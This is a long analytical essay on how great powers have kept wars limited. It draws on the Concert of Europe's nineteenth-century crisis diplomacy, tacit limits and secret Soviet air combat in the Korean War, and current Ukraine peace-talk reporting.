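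In mid-November American envoys asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in exchange for joining NATO, according to 444.hu's *Zelenszkij szerint az amerikaiak felvetették, hogy Ukrajna a Donbaszért cserébe NATO-tag lehetne* (2026). Ukraine would still lie between Russia and the rest of NATO, but as a member of the alliance rather than a state pledged to neutrality. Zelensky repeated that Ukraine would not cede territory and said it would never recognize the occupied land as Russian. He also said he would consult the public if the United States and the other members really committed themselves.

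The envoys have also discussed a freeze along the front line, backed by guarantees modelled on NATO's promise of collective defence. But they have privately ruled out American troops or bases in Ukraine, according to Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Zelensky wants a written statement of who would respond to an attack and how. According to the newspaper, the main difficulty is finding guarantees strong enough for Ukraine that Russia would also accept.

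Russia objects to both ideas. The Russian outlet Ukraina.ru reported in *России победить, Украине — выжить* (2026) that Moscow still rules out NATO membership for Ukraine. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov opposes a freeze because it would not require Europe to recognize four Ukrainian provinces as Russian.

American officials have told their European and Ukrainian counterparts that they expect a deal by early January 2027, according to Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Trump denies setting a deadline. If Werner and Yuen are right, a ceasefire that both sides accept mainly because Washington is in a hurry would be less likely to last.

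Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States last met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange. Al-Ahed News' *Moscow Expects New Ukraine Peace Talks by Year End* (2026) reported that the Kremlin hopes for another round before the end of the year, but the three governments have not set a date.

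## The Concert of Europe

A concert is a small group of great powers that consult before acting and restrain one another without a standing organization. The original example is the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers of the nineteenth century tried to limit wars.

In November 1815 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, which had defeated Napoleon together, agreed to keep meeting to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. They admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 meetings between 1814 and 1913. Fewer than ten were congresses, which monarchs or foreign ministers attended in person. After 1822 the powers mostly held conferences instead, where the host government dealt with the other powers' ambassadors. The Concert had no headquarters or staff, and almost no written procedures.

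Historians have worked out its rules from treaties and from how the powers behaved. Four of them bear on keeping wars local:

- No power changed the map of Europe without the consent of the others.
- In a crisis, a power consulted the others before it acted.
- Nobody openly humiliated a great power. The others would not, for example, invite a great power's smaller enemy to a conference.
- Powers that intervened somewhere gave up any separate gains. When Britain, France and Russia intervened in the Greek revolt in 1827, they promised to seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights.

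In the game between two outside powers, consultation makes each more confident that the other will stay out. If both promise to take no gains, a power that stays out also loses less when the other goes in.

A concert includes the powers that its members most want to restrain, unlike an alliance, which unites its members against an outside enemy. Each power in a concert decides case by case whether to act, whereas collective security would oblige it to resist any aggressor.

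Alliances could serve the same purpose as a concert. In *The Conduct of Conduct*, McMillan (2007) argues that eighteenth-century governments made alliances mainly to thwart rivals, but that after 1815 they often made them to restrain the ally itself. Britain joined Russia over Greece largely to keep Russia from acting alone. McMillan acknowledges that such efforts failed very often, and this one did. In October 1827 the joint fleet destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino in a battle nobody had planned, and six months later Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire anyway.

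### Belgium, 1830 to 1832

The peacemakers of 1815 had joined Belgium to the Netherlands as a barrier against France. When the Belgians rebelled in August 1830, several powers had a reason to send troops. Tsar Nicholas I wanted to restore the authority of the Dutch king, William I, and Prussia also favoured the Dutch. Many people in France, which had just had a revolution, sympathized with the Belgians or hoped to annex the country. Britain did not want France or Prussia to expand there.

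France warned Prussia that it would resist a Prussian intervention. According to Slantchev, Prussia believed the warning, would not fight without the other powers, and kept the Russian army from marching through its territory. In late November an uprising in Warsaw diverted the tsar's troops.

Meanwhile, representatives of the five powers had begun meeting in London. They called for a ceasefire and in December accepted that Belgium would separate from the Netherlands. In January 1831 they promised one another not to seek territory, exclusive influence or "isolated advantage" in Belgium. The new French king, Louis-Philippe, kept to this promise when the Belgians offered their throne to his second son. He turned the offer down, and they chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg instead.

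The most dangerous moment came on 2 August 1831, when William rejected the terms and attacked. Leopold asked for help, and France ordered about 50,000 troops into Belgium, saying there was no time to consult. Rather than treat this as an invasion, the conference approved the expedition within days, on the understanding that the five powers would decide together how far the French went and how long they stayed. The French were to leave once the Dutch had withdrawn.

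The Dutch soon retreated, but the French were slow to leave, and their government asked for a small change to the border. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wrote that the French must leave "or we have a general war, and war in a given number of days." France dropped the request and settled for the demolition of several Belgian border forts. Its last troops left at the end of September.

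A Dutch garrison still held the citadel of Antwerp, and in October 1832 Britain and France agreed to remove it by force. The other three powers refused to take part but did not resist. The British navy blockaded the Dutch coast while a French army besieged the citadel, which surrendered in December. According to Slantchev, the French marched home three days later. William accepted the loss of Belgium only in 1839, when the powers guaranteed its neutrality.

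Slantchev attributes France's restraint to threats. The French government knew that annexing Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe, and Palmerston's letter supports him. But the conference probably made the threats easier to use. It had given the French troops a specific task, so Prussia and Britain could wait until the Dutch had left and see whether the French left too, instead of having to guess at French intentions and decide what to do on the day the French marched in.

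Circumstances also favoured the Concert. Louis-Philippe badly needed other monarchs to accept him, and the Polish uprising distracted the one ruler who seemed eager to fight.

### Syria, 1860

In the early summer of 1860, Druze fighters killed thousands of Christians on Mount Lebanon, then part of Ottoman Syria. In July a mob killed thousands more in Damascus. Napoleon III of France wanted to send troops, and Britain suspected that he meant to keep them there.

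The five powers and the Ottoman Empire agreed on terms in Paris in August and signed a convention on 5 September. It allowed up to 12,000 European soldiers. France would provide half immediately, and the governments would decide together who sent the rest if they were needed. The occupation would last six months. The powers also promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any trading rights that other nations could not have.

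About 6,000 French troops began landing in mid-August. The Ottoman foreign minister, Fuad Pasha, had by then restored order in Damascus and begun executing people he held responsible, so the French did little fighting. None of the other powers sent soldiers. Near the end of the six months, France asked for more time. The powers extended the deadline to 5 June 1861 but no further, and the French left that month. The powers and the Ottomans then gave Mount Lebanon a new government under a Christian governor.

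These limits were good focal points because a British consul in Beirut could count the troops coming ashore, and everybody knew the date they had to leave. France would also have taken a considerable risk by staying, since the British navy could have cut off its 6,000 men in Syria. As in Belgium, the agreement set the terms and British power gave France a reason to keep them. Syria was the easier case, though, because no other great power wanted to send an army there.

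### Why did the powers hold back?

Slantchev cites the political scientist Kalevi Holsti's count, in which great powers fought one another 20 times between 1715 and 1814 but only once during the Concert, in the Crimean War. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight such wars between 1815 and 1856. Scholars disagree about what had changed, but few doubt that something had.

Lascurettes sorts scholars of the Concert into three camps. Realists doubt that it achieved anything that power and self-interest would not have achieved without it. Liberals, in the international-relations sense, see it as a forum that made bargaining easier and helped each government learn more about the others. Constructivists think that the statesmen came to share norms or even an identity. Lascurettes places himself between the liberals and the constructivists.

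He counts Slantchev among the realists, which is only partly right. Many realists explain peace by a balance of power, but Slantchev does not. Slantchev points out that in 1816 Russia had 800,000 soldiers, while Britain had 255,000 and the strongest navy. Austria had 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. If Britain and Russia had acted together, nobody could have balanced them.

Four explanations lead to different expectations:

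| Explanation | Why the powers held back | What one should find if it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-enforcing settlement (Slantchev) | The borders of 1815 satisfied Britain and Russia, and changing them would hurt powers strong enough to resist | Dissatisfied powers test the others and retreat. Peace ends when a satisfied power turns against the settlement |
| Changed norms (Schroeder) | The Napoleonic Wars taught statesmen to give up the ruthless competition of the eighteenth century | Powers hold back even when nobody could stop them |
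| Self-conscious management (Jervis) | Leaders dreaded another great war, and frequent contact showed them what others intended | Cooperation is strongest just after the great war and fades as people forget it |
| Fear of revolution | Rulers expected a major war to bring revolution with it | The most threatened monarchies cooperate most closely |

The crisis of 1840 fits Slantchev's explanation well. France was backing Mehemet Ali, the governor of Egypt, against his master, the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers agreed on terms for the two men without consulting France. France mobilized close to half a million soldiers, but in October Louis-Philippe forced his belligerent prime minister to resign, and France backed down. The powers also broke the rule against humiliation in this crisis, since Palmerston told the French ambassador about the agreement only after the four powers had signed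 it. They readmitted France to their meetings the following year.

The historian Paul Schroeder can point to Russia's behaviour after the Greeks rebelled against the sultan in 1821. Tsar Alexander I had a strong pretext for war, and no coalition could have stopped him, but he held back. Slantchev answers that Alexander liked the settlement of 1815 and did not want to wreck it. Both accounts predict Alexander's restraint, so it does not show which is right. His successor, Nicholas, did go to war in 1828, which suggests that much depended on the individual tsar.

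Jervis's explanation requires leaders to trust what they learn from one another. Slantchev objects that the meetings were often bitter and that other terrible wars, including the First World War, led to no such restraint. He cites a study by Dan Lindley, which found that the Concert revealed more about each power's intentions, but that this often helped governments threaten one another effectively. These threats may still have prevented wars, because a government that knows a threat is genuine is less likely to go to war by mistake.

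Fear of revolution explains Austria's policy better than Britain's. At Troppau in 1820, Austria, Russia and Prussia claimed a general right to use force to reverse revolutions that threatened other states. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, rejected this as a rule but did not object to Austria intervening in Italy. Lascurettes considers the quarrel one cause of the Concert's decline. In Belgium, all five powers eventually accepted the outcome of a revolution.

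### The Crimean War

In July 1853 Russia occupied the Ottoman principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia, on the Danube, to press the sultan to recognize its right to protect Orthodox Christians in his empire. Diplomats from the other four powers met in Vienna and drafted a compromise. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government asked for changes. Then a leaked document showed that Russia interpreted the compromise as giving it most of what it had demanded, and Britain and France abandoned the plan. The Ottomans declared war in October, and Britain and France joined them in March 1854. The powers had consulted at length, but consultation alone was not enough to prevent a war.

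Austria and Prussia still stayed out of the fighting. In June 1854 Austria demanded, with Prussian support, that Russia leave the principalities. The Russians withdrew that summer, and Austrian troops moved in by agreement with the sultan. The Austrians now stood between the Russian and Ottoman armies, much as a buffer state would. Britain and France had to attack Russia elsewhere and chose the Crimea. Austria signed an alliance with them in December but never declared war. A year later it helped end the fighting by threatening to join in if Russia refused terms.

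The Concert may have made it easier for Austria and Prussia to stay out of the Crimean War, because the powers were used to negotiating in Vienna and continued to do so during the war. But both would probably have stayed out even if the Concert had never existed. Austria was short of money, and its territory would have become the main battlefield. Prussia had little at stake in the Ottoman Empire and a long border with Russia.

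The Crimean War poses some difficulty for each explanation of the earlier peace. Slantchev argues that the settlement of 1815 satisfied both Britain and Russia, and he says that any attempt by either to change it would count against this view. He does not count the Crimean War, because the settlement did not cover Ottoman land. He is right about what it covered, and one would expect trouble over land it left out, but excluding the war also makes his theory harder to refute.

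Lord Aberdeen, the British prime minister when the Crimean War began, had seen the battlefield of Leipzig in 1813 and hated war. The Russian chancellor, Karl Nesselrode, had attended the Congress of Vienna. Their experience is some evidence against Jervis's argument, which implies that the war came when leaders had forgotten how terrible the Napoleonic Wars were.

Schroeder blames Britain and France for breaking the Concert's first law by setting out to humiliate Russia. But if the powers had absorbed new norms, it is odd that they dropped them so quickly. Fear of revolution does not explain the Concert any better. In 1849 the tsar sent an army to save the Austrian emperor from a revolution in Hungary, yet five years later Austria threatened him with war.

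The peace treaty of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, so Russia lost interest in defending the European settlement and wanted to overturn part of it. Slantchev shows the effect by comparing two wars over Schleswig and Holstein, duchies that the Danish king ruled. In 1848 Prussia invaded to support a German revolt there, and Russia, backed by Britain and France, made Prussia stop. In 1864 Prussia invaded again, with Austria. Russia did nothing, a conference in London failed, and Denmark lost both duchies.

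This is the best evidence for his theory, because the disputes were so similar and Russia's attitude had changed. But they were not identical, since Austria fought beside Prussia only in 1864, and Tsar Alexander II was grateful to Prussia for its help against a Polish revolt in 1863.

### The local wars of 1859 and 1866

In 1858 Napoleon III secretly agreed to help the kingdom of Sardinia drive Austria out of northern Italy. The following March Russia promised him friendly neutrality. Britain and Russia tried to arrange a congress, but Austria lost patience, sent Sardinia an ultimatum and invaded at the end of April. The French and Sardinians won two large battles in June. Prussia then began to mobilize, which threatened France on the Rhine while its best troops were in Italy. Napoleon offered Austria an armistice, and the fighting ended in July.

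Bismarck prepared the war of 1866 in much the same way. He allied with Italy against Austria and encouraged Napoleon to think that France would profit by staying neutral. In May Napoleon proposed a congress. Austria agreed to attend only if no state would gain territory there, a condition close to the old rule of the Concert, and the plan collapsed. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July. Bismarck then made peace quickly and took no Austrian land for Prussia, so France had little time to arm and Austria had less reason to keep fighting.

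Both wars stayed local although the powers never managed to hold a congress. The attackers had made private deals with the states most likely to interfere, fought quickly and limited what they asked of the loser. This fits Gartner and Siverson's account, in which attackers choose victims that nobody will help. Prussia's mobilization probably shortened the war of 1859, but Prussia acted for its own reasons and without a mandate.

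Wars could therefore stay local without the Concert. It may have done more to prevent wars between great powers than to keep wars local. If so, a list of wars that stayed small would miss most of its effect, because it would leave out the wars that the Concert prevented.

Private deals also rewarded outsiders for letting a war happen, which the Concert's rule about separate gains was meant to prevent. France received Savoy and Nice from Sardinia after 1859. In 1866 Napoleon expected territory in return for his neutrality and got none, and his resentment helped bring about the war of 1870.

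### The cost to small states and revolutionaries

The great powers began by deciding the future of smaller states without them. The settlement of 1815 left 38 German states, where more than 350 had existed before Napoleon. Genoa, Venice and Poland did not regain their independence. The king of Saxony lost about half his kingdom, and when he protested, representatives of the powers told him they had come for his consent, not his opinion.

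After 1815, small states were unusually safe from conquest. Lascurettes shows from Fazal's data that no European state lost its independence between 1815 and 1859. But the data evidently leave out the free city of Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846, and they don't measure how often the powers told surviving states how to govern themselves.

To avoid fighting one another, the powers largely stayed out of each other's spheres of influence. Austria could therefore send an army to Naples in 1821 to abolish the new constitution there. In 1823 France invaded Spain and restored the king's absolute power. Austria put down revolts in Parma, Modena and the Papal States in 1831, and Russian troops helped to crush the Hungarians in 1849. None of these interventions led to a war between great powers, but the same restraint meant that no rival power came to help the people being suppressed.

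The Belgians did better because France and Britain were willing to support their independence. Even so, the conference made them give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that they had governed for years.

### A second Concert and proposals for a third

Scholars have dated the Concert's end as early as the 1820s and as late as 1914, but Lascurettes finds the case for the middle of the century strongest. He argues that the revolutions of 1848 fatally weakened the Concert and that the Crimean War made its decline plain. Smith (2024), in *Until the Music Stopped*, argues that the powers founded a second Concert at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. It had seven members, now including Italy and the Ottoman Empire, and its main rule was to respect every member's territory. Smith argues that it lasted until 1908, when Austria-Hungary broke that rule by annexing Bosnia and Herzegovina, which was still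 legally Ottoman. No two great powers fought each other in Europe between 1878 and 1911.

Part of Smith's evidence is a count of how often British and Austrian newspapers mentioned the "Concert of Europe". Use of the phrase peaked around 1878 and again as the second Concert was collapsing, and was higher between those peaks than before 1878. The counts show that people talked about a Concert, as Smith recognizes, but not that it kept the peace. Both peaks also coincided with major crises, when newspapers would have written more about great-power diplomacy in any case. Bismarck's alliances and the fear of a large war could explain much of the peace. The rule about territory also didn't stop Britain from occupying Egypt in 1882 and staying for decades, although Britain left it nominally under the sultan.

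The old methods still sometimes worked after 1908. In 1912 four Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire, and Austria-Hungary and Russia nearly joined a wider war over the results. Sir Edward Grey brought the great powers' ambassadors together in London, where they agreed to create an independent Albania. This met Austria's demand to keep Serbia away from the Adriatic, and both Austria and Russia stayed out of the fighting. In July 1914 Grey proposed another conference, but Germany refused, and a concert has no way to make its members attend.

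In 2021 Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposed a global concert made up of the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia (New Statesman, 2021). The members would consult informally and continuously, and leave binding decisions to existing bodies such as the United Nations. In the version published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they argue that G7 and G20 summits are occasional events at which leaders haggle over communiqués, and that vetoes paralyse the Security Council. An informal group that included autocracies might bargain more honestly.

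Haass and Kupchan's colleague Stewart Patrick calls their proposal anachronistic in *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* and warns that it could create more problems than it solves. In *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Alexandroff and Bradford give the two credit for admitting how much rivalry now shapes world politics but, as their title suggests, doubt that a new body is the answer.

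Choosing the members would be difficult. In 1815 the great powers were fairly obvious. A study group that included Lascurettes ranked modern candidates by eight measures, including population, military spending and contributions to peacekeeping, and came up with possible concerts of 10, 13 or 17 members. A larger group would be more representative but would find it harder to agree. Countries left out would have the same complaint as Saxony and Belgium.

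A more serious problem arose in 2022, when Russia, one of the six proposed members, invaded Ukraine and tried to change a border by force, which the original Concert existed to prevent. The others could have expelled Russia and lost their means of restraining it, or kept it in and negotiated over Ukraine's territory. Haass and Kupchan could reply that a working concert might have settled the dispute before the invasion. That would have required Russia and the United States to agree on Ukraine's place in Europe, which they had failed to do for years in other forums.

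Slantchev's account also gives reason for doubt. He expects settlements like that of 1815 to be very rare, because it took a great war for the winners to be able to redraw the map in a way that satisfied the strongest states. Land was also a better measure of power then than it is now. On his view, the powers could cooperate at their meetings because the settlement had already removed most of their reasons to fight in Europe, and a new concert would have to begin without such a settlement.

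Kupchan has since developed the idea into a system of several informal steering groups, alongside regions that follow their own rules. In *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, a Georgetown School of Foreign Service interview about a book announced for October 2026, he says governments should build the next order before another great-power war rather than after it. If Slantchev is right, they would be trying to build it without the circumstances that made the first Concert possible.

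## Unspoken limits in the Korean War

The limits in the Korean War were mostly tacit, whereas the members of the Concert could agree on theirs explicitly at meetings of their ambassadors in London or Vienna. When Chinese and American troops began fighting each other in the autumn of 1950, their governments had no diplomatic relations, and armistice talks were still more than eight months away.

The war began on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The United States and fifteen other countries sent troops to defend the South under a United Nations command. China sent a large army to save the North, and Soviet pilots secretly joined in. Although many countries took part, the fighting hardly spread beyond Korean territory.

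### Bargaining without words

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can settle on limits without talking. He asked people to imagine that they had to meet a stranger in New York but could not arrange a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains to New York arrived at Grand Central, so the place that stood out probably depended on what they had in common.

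Two sides in a war disagree about where a limit should lie, but both may prefer almost any limit to a wider war. Schelling argued that they are likely to settle on a focal point, such as a river, a coastline, a frontier or a parallel of latitude. The line does not have to be fair or easy to defend. An army that halts at a river gives its opponent a good idea of where it means to stay. If it halts twelve kilometres past the river, the opponent will wonder why it wouldn't go on to fifteen.

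For the same reason, differences of kind make better limits than differences of degree. Two governments that mean to use no nuclear weapons can both be sure of the limit, and a single explosion would show that one of them had broken it. If they mean to use only a few, each has to guess how many the other will accept, how large they can be and what they may hit. A government may drop three bombs believing the limit is five, when its enemy thinks it is two. Schelling made a similar point about poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against one another in the Second World War.

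This theory is easier to apply after a war than before it. Korea had at least three conspicuous lines: the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South since 1945; the narrow waist of the peninsula further north; and the Yalu River, which forms most of the border with China. The parallel failed as a limit within four months of the war's start.

### China's warnings

By September 1950 the North Koreans had driven the defenders into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army, which soon collapsed. On 27 September President Truman approved instructions that let MacArthur cross the parallel only if neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent major forces into North Korea, announced that it would, or threatened to resist.

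The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said publicly on 30 September that China would not "supinely tolerate" an invasion of its neighbour. Early on 3 October he told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, though not if only South Koreans did. American troops crossed on 7 October. Mao Zedong ordered his army into the war the next day and, after hesitating further, sent it across the Yalu in the second half of October.

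Zhou had offered a simple limit, based on the nationality of the troops. Washington did not accept the parallel as a limit. Its ambassador to the United Nations had called it "imaginary". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought it useless for defence and expected North Korea to attack again if the war stopped there.

Acheson, the secretary of state, discounted Zhou's message because China had risked nothing by sending it. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, quotes a memorandum of 4 October in which Acheson pointed out that China could disavow a private talk with an ambassador. If the Chinese wanted to join the "poker game", he said, they would have to put more on the table. Acheson's objection is the same as Fearon's point about bluffing. American officials also distrusted Panikkar, whom they considered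 too friendly to Beijing.

American commanders thought China was too weak to intervene effectively. MacArthur told Truman on Wake Island on 15 October that if the Chinese tried to reach Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, there would be "the greatest slaughter". He also argued that the Chinese could have intervened decisively in the first two months but had missed their chance. The political scientist Anne Sartori has suggested another reason, that China had lost credibility by threatening to take Taiwan and not doing it. Slantchev is sceptical, because Truman sent a fleet to protect Taiwan as soon as the Korean War broke out.

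The Americans' doubts had some basis. Mao had drafted a telegram promising Stalin troops, but his colleagues disagreed, and he instead told the Soviet ambassador that it was better to wait. When Zhou spoke to Panikkar, China's leaders had apparently not yet decided whether to carry out the threat.

### Would a believable warning have been enough?

Slantchev thinks war would have followed even if Washington had believed Zhou. He supports this with a model in which a defender decides how far to mobilize without knowing how much its challenger values the prize. The challenger then gives up or mobilizes in turn. The defender concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger decides whether to attack. Mobilizing costs money whatever happens, but it improves a side's chances in a war and so gives it more reason to fight. Most earlier models included only one of these effects.

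In one of his numerical examples, the prize is worth 0.6 to the defender and anything from 0 to 1 to the challenger, with every value equally likely. The defender's best choice is to mobilize 0.25. A challenger who values the prize at less than 0.36 gives up, and one who values it at 0.55 or more mobilizes 0.50, which is enough to make the defender concede. A challenger in between doesn't value the prize enough to mobilize that much, so it mobilizes less and fights. The chance of war is 19 percent at the outset and about 30 percent once the challenger has mobilized.

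Suppose the challenger values the prize at 0.5. If the defender had known this, it would have mobilized 0.37 and the challenger would have given up. If the defender had mobilized less than about 0.23, the challenger would have forced it to concede. Instead it mobilized 0.25, which is too little to deter an attack but too much for the challenger to frighten it into conceding with a small mobilization. The challenger's mobilization reveals exactly how much it values the prize before the fighting starts, but by then both sides prefer war to backing down.

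Slantchev casts the United States as the defender and treats the success at Inchon as a sudden increase in American mobilization. Before Inchon, he argues, Chinese troops on the parallel could have stopped the Americans from crossing. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, said in 1954 that if Soviet or Chinese forces had openly got there first, "then we could make a deal". After Inchon, China was still strong enough to fight, but only open Soviet support could have made the Americans stop, and Stalin did not want to give it.

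Truman's instructions had named a threat like Zhou's as a reason not to cross. But on 9 October the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to fight any Chinese troops he met in Korea if he had a reasonable chance of success. He met them later that month, but attacked again on 24 November. Britain had meanwhile proposed a buffer zone south of the Yalu, but neither side showed much interest. This supports Slantchev's view that the Americans were willing to risk a war with China.

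They may still have been wrong about what such a war would involve. After the first battles the Chinese broke off contact for about three weeks, which, as Slantchev acknowledges, may have made them look half-hearted. MacArthur's staff estimated there were well under 100,000 Chinese troops in Korea when there were about 300,000. If the US government had known the true number, it might have stopped at the waist of the peninsula. Slantchev says he chose the case to illustrate his model and that it does not test the model. But his evidence suggests that a more convincing message in October would not have been enough by itself to deter the Americans. A Chinese army on the parallel in early September might have deterred them, because it would have made the line clear and shown that crossing it meant fighting China.

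### The limits that held

China's entry did not end all restraint. Both sides continued to observe several limits until the armistice of July 1953.

| Limit | Who observed it | Who benefited directly | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bombing of China or the Soviet Union | The United Nations command | China and the Soviet Union, which kept airfields and depots north of the Yalu | A few attacks by mistake |
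| No nuclear weapons | The United States | China and North Korea | None |
| No attacks on bases in Japan | China and the Soviet Union | The United Nations command, whose bombers flew from there | None |
| No air or submarine campaign against shipping | China and the Soviet Union | The United Nations command, which brought in its supplies by sea | North Korean mines near the coast |

A sanctuary is an area that one side uses to support a war and the other side refrains from attacking. MacArthur complained bitterly about the Chinese sanctuary in Manchuria, but his own forces had one in Japan and at sea. Theirs may have been more valuable, because most of their fuel, ammunition and reinforcements came through one port, Pusan.

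The limits survived some violations. On 8 October 1950 two American fighters strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok by mistake. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, which gave Moscow some reason to think that Washington still meant to leave Soviet territory alone. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988) reports that American aircraft photographed airfields in Manchuria and Shandong in June 1951. Chinese aircraft or guns attacked them, but the war did not widen. The limit evidently covered bombing China but not every flight across its border.

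### Half a bridge

In early November 1950 MacArthur reported that Chinese troops were pouring over the Yalu bridges and ordered his air force to destroy them. Washington stopped the raid hours before it was due to start and told him to bomb nothing within five miles of the border. He protested that the order threatened his army with destruction. The Joint Chiefs then let him bomb only the Korean end of the bridges and told his pilots to stay out of Chinese airspace.

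The order to bomb only the Korean half of the bridges made the attacks more dangerous for pilots. They could not approach from the north, and many had to fly along the river, where Chinese guns on the far bank could fire at them and they could not fire back. A gap in the Korean half would still make a bridge as useless to an army as a gap in the middle. Bombers and carrier aircraft had cut several of the bridges by the end of November, but by then most of the Chinese troops had already crossed, and the river soon froze hard enough for others to walk over.

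The five-mile rule kept American bombs further from China than the river limit did, but it lasted about a day. The distance was a matter of degree, so once MacArthur had a pressing reason to bomb a target four miles from the border, it was hard to explain why four miles was too close. The river limit lasted for the rest of the war, although some American pilots crossed it while chasing enemy aircraft. The river was easy to recognize, and both sides could see bombs falling on the wrong bank. The United States also thought a crossing might bring the Soviet Union openly into the war.

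In November 1950 the United States considered letting pilots follow enemy aircraft a few minutes' flight into Manchuria. This time limit would have been another limit of degree. The allies with forces in Korea objected when the United States consulted them.

The limit at the river protected China but not the people on the Korean side. The raid of 8 November that struck the bridges at Sinuiju also burned much of the town with incendiary bombs. Inside North Korea, American bombing became less restrained as the war went on.

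### Nuclear weapons

In June 1950 the United States had almost 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb ten months earlier, and China had none. American officials considered using the bomb several times during the war, but Dingman shows that they had practical reasons to hold back. Officers doubted that it would work well against small groups of soldiers. In November 1950 State Department officials concluded that the military gains would not justify the risks of splitting the United Nations, America losing respect in Asia, and war with China. Truman and later Eisenhower also feared that the Soviet Union would respond by attacking Japan.

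These reasons might have been enough even if nobody had thought of nuclear weapons as a separate category, but America's allies clearly did. On 30 November 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons had always been under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, promptly announced that he was flying to Washington. When an official called the bomb America's "political ace" in January 1951, Acheson replied that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart, and he wanted to break down the distinction. His complaint is good evidence that the distinction was already restraining American policy.

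In April 1951 Truman made American restraint depend on the enemy's. He had reports of aircraft massed in Manchuria and submarines at Vladivostok, and feared a sudden attack that would cut his troops off from Japan. He transferred nine complete atomic bombs to the air force to send across the Pacific, the first to leave the United States since 1945. Washington then gave MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, qualified authority to answer a major air attack from outside Korea with atomic strikes. In a speech on 11 April Truman said the enemy would be "foolhardy" to widen the fighting. His secretary of defense told a Senate inquiry at least eleven times that the United States would retaliate if the enemy did so.

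This limit was therefore not entirely tacit. It was also hard to define, because fighters from Manchuria were already attacking American aircraft over North Korea. The order seems to have covered bombing raids on troops or bases, but Ridgway had to judge what counted as a major attack. No major attack came, but Dingman doubts that the threat prevented one, since there is no firm evidence that China knew about the atomic bombs on Guam or that anyone had planned such an attack. He also finds that the intelligence reports were less alarming than Truman made them sound.

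Dulles later claimed that a nuclear threat had ended the war. He told *Life* magazine in 1956 that he had sent Beijing an "unmistakable warning". According to Dingman, his words to the Indian prime minister in May 1953 were much milder. Dulles said that if the armistice talks failed, the United States would probably make a greater military effort, which might extend the area of the fighting. When the subject came up again the next day, he let it drop. China had already shifted its position on the return of prisoners, the main obstacle to an armistice, on 30 March, a few weeks after Stalin's death. The American plan for using nuclear weapons also needed a year of preparation.

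That makes an explicit nuclear threat an unlikely explanation for the armistice. Chinese leaders may still have feared the bomb, since they knew without a warning from Dulles that the United States had many. When the war ended, no American nuclear weapon was close enough to Korea to be used there.

### The secret air war

At a meeting in October 1950, Zhou asked Stalin for air cover for the Chinese army. Stalin agreed, with some restrictions, then withdrew the offer and later renewed it on condition that China entered the war first. According to Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, the Soviet air corps fought from November 1950 to July 1953. Its pilots flew from Manchuria in MiG-15s with Chinese or North Korean markings. At first they were not supposed to speak Russian on the radio, but few could fight in another language, and their commanders soon dropped the rule.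 The pilots kept away from the sea and the front line to avoid capture.

American leaders knew about the Soviet pilots, partly because their side could hear Russian on the radio. An intelligence estimate of July 1952 concluded that the United Nations and the Soviet Union were in effect fighting an air war over North Korea. But Truman's administration did not publicize this. According to Lineer, it accused the Soviet Union of every other wrong but not of taking part in the combat.

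*Facing Off and Saving Face* (Carson 2015) argues that both governments kept quiet to prevent the war from growing. Carson borrows the idea of a "backstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people help one another avoid embarrassment. A government that acts backstage can go beyond the public limits of a war without putting its opponents under pressure to respond. The opponents may know what is happening and keep the secret too, which Carson calls "tacit collusion".

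Suppose an American president rates the harm from bombing the Soviet pilots' airfields at 4, because it might start a much larger war. He rates the harm from ignoring the pilots at 1 if the public does not know about them and 6 if it does, because voters will think him weak. He will then ignore the pilots while they are secret and bomb the airfields if the news gets out. Both he and Soviet leaders who want to avoid the bombing therefore have good reason to keep the secret.

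Carson tests the argument on several interventions in the war, using newly available documents on the air battles. The American silence is particularly strong evidence for it, because proof that Soviet pilots were killing Americans would have been excellent propaganda. Nitze later gave much the same explanation, recalling that the public would have expected the government to act if it had published the facts, and that the government did not want a more serious conflict with the Soviet Union. He was recalling this long afterwards, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

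The secrecy may have had other reasons. Lineer emphasizes that neither side was strong enough to be sure of winning a world war. That fits Carson's account, since a government that didn't want a larger war would also want to avoid public demands for one. But such a government might have been able to resist those demands. In April 1951 Truman dismissed MacArthur, a popular general who wanted to take the war to China, and put up with the outcry. Washington may also have wanted to hide how much of the enemy's radio traffic it could hear.

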